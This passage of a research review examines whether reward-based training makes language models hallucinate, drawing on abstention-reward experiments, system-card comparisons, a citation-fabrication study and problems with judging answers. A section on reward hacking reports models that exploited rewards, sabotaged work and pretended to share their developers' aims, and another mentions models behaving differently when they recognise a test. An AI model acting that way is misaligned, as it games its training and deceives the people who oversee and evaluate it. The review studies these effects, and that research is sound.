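That is far less than the 0.69 for learning to solve the problem in the earlier example. Restoring the lost abstentions would also require changing the policy. KL divergence measures how much the output probabilities have changed, regardless of whether the new outputs are more truthful.

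The behaviour a reward favours matters as well as how far the policy moves. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Qwen3-8B initially made errors in 61.9% of its claims in long answers and in 60.6% of its short answers. Reinforcement learning that rewarded consistency with retrieved documents reduced hallucination more than SFT, DPO or reinforcement learning with other rewards. The runs with other rewards also trained on the model's own responses, so on-policy training alone cannot explain why this reward did better.

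Measuring where the policy drifts would be more informative. *Features as Rewards* (2026) describes a method that checks the names and other specific details in a response, then calculates the divergence separately for details supported by evidence and for unsupported ones. Two models with the same total divergence could differ greatly on this measure, for example if one had changed mostly its false claims and the other mostly its true ones.

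### Whether learned abstention carries over

*CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well a policy trained to abstain on one dataset performs on others. The reward for answering starts from +1 or −1 and subtracts a penalty when the model's confidence does not match the result. The reward for abstaining ranges from −0.5 to 0.5 and depends on the other rollouts for the same question. If one of those other rollouts is right and five are wrong, there is an estimated probability of about 94% that the model answers correctly less than half the time, and abstaining earns about 0.44. If four are right and two are wrong, abstaining earns about −0.27.

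They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct separately on Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA, with five retrieved passages for each question, and tested each model on all three. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so a model that always abstains scores 0. The models trained on Natural Questions and HotpotQA scored above 0 on both of the other datasets. The model trained on TriviaQA did less well:

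| Test questions | Prompt only, no training | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | −9.11 | 14.40 | 9.70 |
| HotpotQA | −11.61 | 5.14 | −1.38 |

Even on HotpotQA, a model trained on TriviaQA scored about 10 points higher than one instructed to abstain when unsure. But the trained model still gave more wrong answers than right ones.

Training on TriviaQA may have made the model too willing to answer because the questions were easier. Based on the precision and error rates that Zhang and colleagues report, their model attempted about 76% of TriviaQA questions after training on that dataset. The models trained on Natural Questions and HotpotQA attempted only 39% and 36% of the questions from their own datasets. A policy that has learned to answer most questions would make more errors on harder ones. The cross-dataset test covers only CalibraRL,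 so it does not show whether CalibraRL's reward transfers better than a fixed +1, 0, −1 reward. The shift is also mild, because all three datasets consist of factual questions with short answers.

Other studies give mixed results. The models in *GRACE* (2026) learn to answer from supplied evidence and to abstain when it is insufficient. Their overall accuracy was an average of 2 percentage points lower when they were trained on one dataset and tested on another. Zhai and colleagues report that their model abstained more on unanswerable questions from PopQA, a set of factual questions outside its training domains, but also declined somewhat more of the answerable questions.

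*When Silence Is Golden* (2026) found that abstention transferred much less well from TimeQA, whose questions depend on dates and periods. SFT on TimeQA's easier questions gave models some ability to abstain on other kinds of question, but reinforcement learning made them overconfident. The paper concludes that abstention is difficult to transfer outside the training domain.

The hallucination-tax study tested a larger shift, from mathematics to unanswerable factual questions. Abstention carried over, but this could also be because the models refused all questions outside mathematics.

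### Habits learned from exploitable rewards

Research on reward hacking offers indirect evidence that habits can spread beyond the training task. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained assistants on a series of increasingly exploitable tasks. The exploits ranged from simple ways of satisfying the letter of an instruction to tampering with the reward itself. In another experiment, researchers fine-tuned models on many demonstrations of harmless-looking reward hacks. The models then exploited rewards in new settings and, in some cases, behaved badly in ways unrelated to rewards.

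*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) discusses a 2025 study in which MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used reinforcement learning to train a model in realistic coding environments. After the model learned to exploit the rewards, it showed wider misbehaviour in some evaluations, including sabotage and pretending to share its developers' aims. Certain changes to the training reduced these effects.

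Some of this spread does not require a reward during training. Models learned by imitation both from the demonstrations of reward hacks and in a separate experiment, where fine-tuning on insecure code led to misbehaviour on unrelated prompts. The coding study is more relevant to the effect of rewards, but it measured misaligned behaviour, not how often the model made false statements. Exploiting a reward and making false statements can occur separately, for example when a model cheats on a software test or invents a birthday.

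The hallucination tax is more direct evidence that a habit of answering can spread to other kinds of questions. After training on solvable mathematics problems, models were also less likely to abstain on factual questions, though it is unknown how much of that change was due to the reward.

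## Why the evidence does not yet isolate the reward as the cause

Claims that reward-based training makes models hallucinate often rest on comparisons between released models. These comparisons are hard to interpret because a new model usually differs from the old one in its data, size and prompts as well as its reward.

### From o1 to GPT-6 Astra

In April 2025, OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, two models it had trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. In their system card, a report on safety tests, OpenAI (2025) compared them with its earlier reasoning model o1. The tests included PersonQA, a set of questions about people based on publicly available facts, and SimpleQA.

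| | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA: accuracy | 47% | 49% | 20% |
| SimpleQA: hallucination rate | 44% | 51% | 79% |
| PersonQA: accuracy | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| PersonQA: hallucination rate | 16% | 33% | 48% |

The hallucination rate on PersonQA doubled from o1 to o3. Willison (2025) questioned on his blog whether this deserved dozens of headlines and noted that OpenAI had apparently shared no further details of the test.

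OpenAI observed that o3 "tends to make more claims overall", both right and wrong. Each model's accuracy and hallucination rates never add up to more than 100%, so both are probably shares of all questions, with abstentions making up the rest. If so, o1 attempted 63% of PersonQA questions and o3 attempted 92%, giving 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones per 100 questions. Of the questions it attempted, o3 got 64% right, compared with 75% for o1, but this doesn't necessarily mean o3 knew less, because it attempted many more questions.

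Comparing o1 with o3 also cannot show the effect of adding a reward, because OpenAI trained both models with reinforcement learning. It described their training data only in broad terms and did not disclose the reward functions. It attributed o4-mini's poor results on PersonQA to the model's smaller size, but said more research was needed to explain the difference between o1 and o3.

More recently, The Next Web (2026) reported that OpenAI's hallucination rate had fallen from 12.2% to 4.2% with GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. We cannot compare these figures directly with those from 2025 unless the questions, prompts and scoring were the same. The fall shows that heavy use of reinforcement learning need not keep raising the rate, but OpenAI could have achieved the reduction with a different reward, better data or more frequent abstention.

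Frequent abstention clearly matters to the error rate of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial summary of the model's system card, the model got 12.1% of a multilingual set of factual questions wrong, the lowest rate of the models compared, and answered "Unsure" to 55.2%. It therefore attempted about 45% of the questions and got about 27% of those wrong. A low share of wrong answers combined with many abstentions doesn't establish the summary's claim that the model is well calibrated. The card's false-premise test also changed, so its results are not comparable with those in Anthropic's earlier cards.

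A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "verbalized metagaming", a model's reasoning about how it will be graded or rewarded. If such reasoning made a model guess less during tests, its measured hallucination rate would be lower than its rate in ordinary use.

### The same kind of reward with opposite results

*Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* compares many released reasoning models with ordinary counterparts and groups the reasoning models by training method. The table shows some of the pairs, with the ordinary model's accuracy first.

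| Training | Models | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | DeepSeek-V3 / DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8% → 28.5% | 76.8% → 79.0% |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | GLM-4-32B-Base / GLM-4-Z1-32B | 8.4% → 9.0% | 68.1% → 70.8% |
| Reinforcement learning only | Qwen2.5-7B / DeepMath-Zero | 5.3% → 5.9% | 54.5% → 34.4% |
| Reinforcement learning only | Qwen2.5-32B / DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7% → 5.9% | 64.1% → 58.5% |
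| SFT only | Llama-3.1-8B / R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 7.2% → 3.9% | 63.2% → 47.2% |

Developers used verifiable rewards for the first four pairs, yet accuracy rose on both benchmarks for two of them and mostly fell for the other two. Accuracy also fell after SFT alone. The use of a verifiable reward therefore does not predict whether accuracy rises or falls.

Some of the comparisons are looser than the grouping suggests. The starting model for DeepSeek-R1 was too expensive to run, so the researchers compared R1 with DeepSeek-V3, a finished chat model. Another comparison is between Qwen3-32B with reasoning switched on and the same model with it switched off. The weights are identical, so the difference comes from reasoning before answering, not from training.

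The paper also measures only accuracy, which counts abstentions and unfinished answers as errors. In response to one question about a television episode, DeepMath-Zero repeated a line of dialogue and never gave a final answer. A judge model found this kind of repetition in 17.8% of DeepMath-Zero's wrong outputs on SimpleQA, compared with 5.6% for GLM-4-Z1-32B. Such repetition is a failure, but it does not mislead a user the way an invented fact does.

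To look for a cause, the researchers trained a classifier to predict from a model's internal activations whether its answer would be right. The classifier was less accurate on models trained with only SFT or only reinforcement learning. The researchers took this as a sign that these models had lost information about their own uncertainty. But nine of the ten reported classifier accuracies are identical to the models' own accuracies on TriviaQA. A classifier that always predicted that the answer would be right would produce the same figures, so they are not evidence of lost information.

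The researchers did not train any models themselves. They acknowledge that a stricter study would control the training data, the number of updates and other settings. According to the January 2026 survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, it is still debated whether reasoning models hallucinate more after the full sequence of training stages.

Comparing a model with itself at different reasoning lengths removes most of these differences. *HalluWorld* (2026), a benchmark that checks answers against a known artificial world, reports an overall hallucination rate of 4.8% for GPT-5.5 both with reasoning disabled and with a high reasoning budget. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate was 7.2% without reasoning and 8.1% with the largest budget. Longer reasoning alone therefore had little effect on the overall rates, although Claude's rate on questions about cause and effect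 rose from 19.7% to 27.1%.

### Following invented citations through training

Comparing checkpoints from the same training run avoids many of the problems with comparing finished models. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, used this approach to study invented references. A reward model may favour answers that appear well sourced without verifying the sources, and so score an invented citation as highly as a real one. Naboulsi registered the hypotheses and analysis before collecting answers from the models.

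The 900 questions covered US federal case law, science and medicine. In each field, 100 questions asked about well-known works, 100 about real but obscure works (cited between 2 and 49 times), and 100 about works that do not exist. To check that these last works did not exist, Naboulsi searched four databases for similar titles and rejected any candidate too close to a real one.

The twelve checkpoints came from three training runs, for Tulu 3 with 8 billion parameters, Tulu 3 with 70 billion and OLMo 2 with 13 billion. For each run, Naboulsi tested the base model and the versions after SFT, after DPO and at the end of training. The final stage for Tulu 3 was RLVR. Every checkpoint answered every question under four prompts:

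- the plain question;
- a request for at least two academic citations;
- a statement that admitting uncertainty is better than giving a wrong citation;
- a request for a long answer, with no mention of sources.

This produced 43,200 answers. An answer counted as fabricated if it contained at least one false citation. An answer without citations counted as honest. The main analysis excluded an answer only if none of its citations could be confirmed or refuted.

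On obscure works, the estimated share of fabricated answers rose from 4.8% for base models to 56.7% at the end of training. Naboulsi had predicted a steeper rise for these works than for well-known ones, because a model is unlikely to recall them and likely to fabricate an answer instead. Averaged over the stages, the odds of fabrication (its probability divided by the probability of an honest answer) grew by a factor of 2.41 per stage on well-known works. The growth factor for obscure works was 1.09 times as large, with a 95% confidence interval for this ratio from 0.98 to 1.21. Because the interval includes 1, which would mean no difference, the result did not support the prediction.

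With twelve checkpoints, the study had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. Naboulsi added three more, which raised the chance to 83% before correction for multiple tests, and the further factor became 0.93. Fabrication on obscure works still rose, from 8.1% to 44.8%, but there was again no sign that it rose more steeply there than elsewhere.

This counts against the idea that training taught the models to invent citations specifically when a real one was hard to find, but it does not rule out a broader effect of reward. If the reward increased with the number of citations, an extra citation would raise it on any question, and fabrication could rise on all of them.

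### Most of the rise came before any reward

The timing is harder to explain if the reward is the cause. The table shows how often the twelve checkpoints cited any source, averaged over the three training runs, and their odds of fabrication relative to the base models.

| Stage | Answers with a citation | Odds of fabrication, relative to base |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 15% | 1 |
| After SFT | 61% | 10.0 |
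| After DPO | 80% | 17.1 |
| End of training | 80% | 17.0 |

Most of the increase had happened by the end of SFT, before any reward had scored the models' responses. DPO added a smaller increase, and the final stage added none. Tulu 3's verifiers check mathematics and instruction following, so the final stage is a small test of whether such a reward also affects responses to requests for references, and there is no sign that it did in these models.

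SFT could still pass on habits that a reward produced in another model. If some of the example responses came from a model already trained with a reward, imitating them might reproduce that model's tendency to cite too much. The study cannot detect this indirect effect.

The table also shows that base models rarely cited anything. OLMo 2's base model did so in only 5.3% of its answers, compared with 76.3% for the finished model. The low fabrication rates for base models are therefore not evidence of honesty, because an answer without a citation cannot contain a false one. Training could have raised fabrication just by making the models cite more, even if their chance of getting a citation right had stayed the same.

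### What happens when the prompt asks for sources

Naboulsi's clearest result comes from changing the prompt while keeping each model's weights fixed. These are the estimated shares of fabricated answers for the original twelve checkpoints:

| | Plain question | Citations requested | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base models | 9.0% | 0.8% | −8.3 points |
| After SFT, DPO or final training | 34.2% | 73.7% | +39.5 points |

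The request raised fabrication in the trained models across all three fields. Longer answers have more room for citations, but asking only for a longer answer led to a fabrication rate of about 45%, so length cannot explain most of the increase. Adding the three checkpoints barely changed the rise in trained models, which was 39.8 points.

The fall in base models is less reliable. One of the added checkpoints, the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, fabricated citations in 47.8% of its answers to plain questions and in 71.7% of its answers when asked for sources. With this model included, the average fall in base models was only 1.8 points. Naboulsi does not know why it behaves like the trained models.

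Much of the effect in trained models comes from citing more often. When Naboulsi held the number of citations fixed in the larger analysis, the odds ratio comparing trained and base models' responses to the request fell from 6.75 to 2.28. This drop does not cleanly separate the effect of citing more often from the rest of the effect, because the request changes the number of citations, and each additional citation gives an answer another chance to count as fabricated.

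Naboulsi also built a simple preference model from visible features, such as the number of citations and whether their format looked right, without checking whether the sources existed. It preferred responses from OLMo 2's finished model to those from its base model 85.8% of the time, but only 51.6% of the time when both responses had the same number of citations. This shows that a reward that ignores whether sources exist could favour models that fabricate more, because it favours responses with more citations. But the preference model is a stand-in for the reward, and the developers of these models did not use it to train them.

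Naboulsi's answer to whether fake citations are reward hacking is "possibly, but not proven". The main alternative explanation is that training teaches a model to follow instructions, so when someone asks for sources and the model cannot look them up, it invents some. The experiment with longer answers rules out length as the explanation but cannot distinguish compliance from reward hacking. The results also cover only open models with 8 to 72 billion parameters, so they may not apply to the much larger closed models behind popular chatbots.

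### Four explanations and their predictions

A model may give a false answer because training rewarded guessing, because it lacks the fact, because it is following an instruction it cannot fulfil truthfully, or because it has the fact but does not use it. These explanations lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | When errors should be most common | What should reduce them |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive to guess | When the model is unsure and training has rewarded attempts | Scoring abstentions above wrong answers during training |
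| Missing knowledge | When the question concerns obscure facts | Supplying the facts |
| Instruction following | When the prompt asks for something the model cannot supply | Dropping the request or explicitly allowing abstention |
| Knowledge present but not used | When a misleading association competes with a fact the model can recall | Putting the fact in the prompt or checking the answer against it |

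In the trials that changed only the score for abstaining, wrong answers fell sharply when abstaining scored better than guessing, which supports the first prediction. These trials show that an incentive can change how often a model guesses, but not how much of a released model's hallucination comes from its incentives. Missing knowledge and SFT on unfamiliar facts can each cause errors without any reward. The held-out comparison in the memorization study links particular falsehoods to rollouts that earned a reward, but it does not show how often users would see those falsehoods.

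The effect of a single change can also have several explanations. Supplying a document helps whether the model lacked the fact or failed to use it. Permission to abstain helps both a model that was guessing and one that was complying with the request. In Naboulsi's study, 31.9% of answers included citations when the model was told that uncertainty was preferable to a wrong citation, compared with 67.7% for the plain question. Either an incentive to guess or a habit of compliance could explain that difference.

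More than one of these explanations can also be true. A model trained to comply with requests will attempt more citations, and many will be false because it hasn't learned the literature well enough. If a reward trained it to comply, the reward is part of the cause, even though it never favoured statements for being false. How often the model attempts a citation and how often its attempts are accurate may therefore have different causes.

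### Facts a model can recall but fails to use

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, designed a test to separate missing knowledge from knowledge that a model fails to use. Part of their benchmark, TrapQA, consists of 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gives a description that fits both people and then adds a fact that rules one of them out. For example, a question might ask the model to choose between Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein and say that the physicist did not formulate special relativity. A model may still pick Einstein because it strongly associates him with the theory.

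Hu and colleagues also asked each model two separate questions about the deciding fact, one for each scientist. If the model answered both correctly but chose the wrong person, it probably had the knowledge it needed. The next table gives each model's error rate when it saw only the two names and the description, and its error rate when it also saw both scientists' profiles. It also gives the share of names-only errors where the model had answered both separate questions correctly.

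| Model and reasoning setting | Names only | With profiles | Errors with both facts known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low | 23.9% | 0.2% | 60.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 6.2% | 0.0% | 36.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, chat | 37.2% | 3.4% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoner | 10.6% | 0.0% | 45.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, low | 2.5% | 0.0% | 78.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, high | 3.2% | 0.0% | 80.4% |
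| GPT-5.2, low | 11.8% | 0.0% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2, high | 10.3% | 0.0% | 53.0% |

The models compared the scientists almost perfectly when given their profiles. Without the profiles, the models answered both separate questions correctly in between 36% and 80% of the cases where they got the comparison wrong, though some of those correct answers may have been lucky guesses. No model got both questions wrong in more than 5.5% of its errors in any setting.

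Missing knowledge still made errors more likely. GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort chose the wrong scientist on 37.2% of the questions for which it lacked one or both facts, and on 6.3% of those for which it lacked neither. Most of its errors were on questions with no missing facts only because those made up 87% of the total.

A second set of 500 questions put the deciding information in the prompt. For example, a person wants to visit a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. The short distance suggests walking, but the car has to get there too. Error rates on these questions ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek's chat model.

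Hu and colleagues propose that frequent associations in pretraining text override the relevant fact. Fame alone does not explain the errors, because every model did better when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. The researchers therefore suspect more specific associations, such as those between a person and an award or institution, but they could not inspect the pretraining data to test this.

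TrapQA shows that a wrong answer does not always mean the model lacks the relevant fact, but it provides little evidence about the role of rewards. Hu and colleagues tested finished models and had no versions from before reward-based training for comparison. The questions also forced a choice between two options, so a model could not avoid an error by abstaining. Some of the failures might come from a reward that favoured quick, confident answers, or they might already exist after pretraining.

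### How the measurement can change the result

Studies also differ in which responses they count as hallucinations. If a model replies "I don't know", Naboulsi would count the reply as honest, while *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* would count it as an error because it is not a correct answer. TrapQA's scoring would do the same because the reply names neither option. A reward that increased abstention could therefore appear to reduce hallucination in one study and increase it in another.

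Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PhantomBench*, define hallucination in a way that seems to avoid the problem. They invented more than 60,000 plausible terms and names, such as a conference called "Methods in Intelligent Human", and discarded any that appeared in a collection of 2.3 trillion tokens of text. Any answer that treats one of them as real is false, so their hallucination rate is the share of responses that do not abstain. Among the six models they tested on the full benchmark, the rate ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B.

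But models that often abstained on invented concepts also tended to abstain more on real ones, so a low rate may reflect general caution rather than an ability to recognize invented concepts. The rate also depended on how the question was worded. Across the six models, it was 16.2% when the prompt asked whether the concept existed and 33.4% when it asked what the concept meant. A comparison of two training methods from different studies could therefore give a different result if the studies worded the question differently.

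Even with an agreed definition, someone has to apply it to thousands of responses. Suppose that a judge correctly flags a share s of the false responses and wrongly flags a share f of the true ones. If t is the true hallucination rate, then

measured rate = s × t + f × (1 − t)

With s = 0.8 and f = 0.2, true rates of 10% and 60% become measured rates of 26% and 56%, so a difference of 50 points shrinks to 30. The judge can also create a difference where none exists if its error rates vary between models. Two models with a true rate of 10% would have measured rates of 26% and 35% if f were 0.2 for one and 0.3 for the other. This could happen if one model cited more works that the judge had trouble finding.

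Naboulsi's study shows how large these errors can be. It first checked each citation with an automatic search of databases such as Crossref and PubMed, which matched human labels for only 46% of a sample of 50 citations. Adding a language-model judge that could search the web raised agreement to 96%. However, 88% of the citations in the sample were real, so labelling every citation as real would have given 88% agreement.

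A second sample of 150 citations contained more fabrications. After the sample was weighted to match the full set, the judge agreed with the human labels 71.9% of the time, compared with 54.6% for calling every citation real. The judge labelled 60 citations as fabricated and was right about 48 of them. Naboulsi supplied all the human labels, so their reliability can't be checked against a second annotator's.

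The judge also became more likely to label citations as fabricated during the study. It labeled 36.9% of the first 16,500 citations as fabricated and 49.1% of the next 7,500, although the mix of material was nearly the same. Naboulsi found no sign that this shift affected some training stages more than others, so it probably does not explain the rise in fabrication after SFT.

The registered procedure also accepted every citation the databases had confirmed, but only 12 of 20 such citations in the second sample were correct. Naboulsi therefore had the judge re-examine 6,852 database-confirmed citations. The estimated rate of fabrication in trained models asked for sources rose from 57.2% to 73.7%, and the estimated effect of asking for sources grew from 25.5 to 39.5 percentage points, although the models and their answers had not changed.
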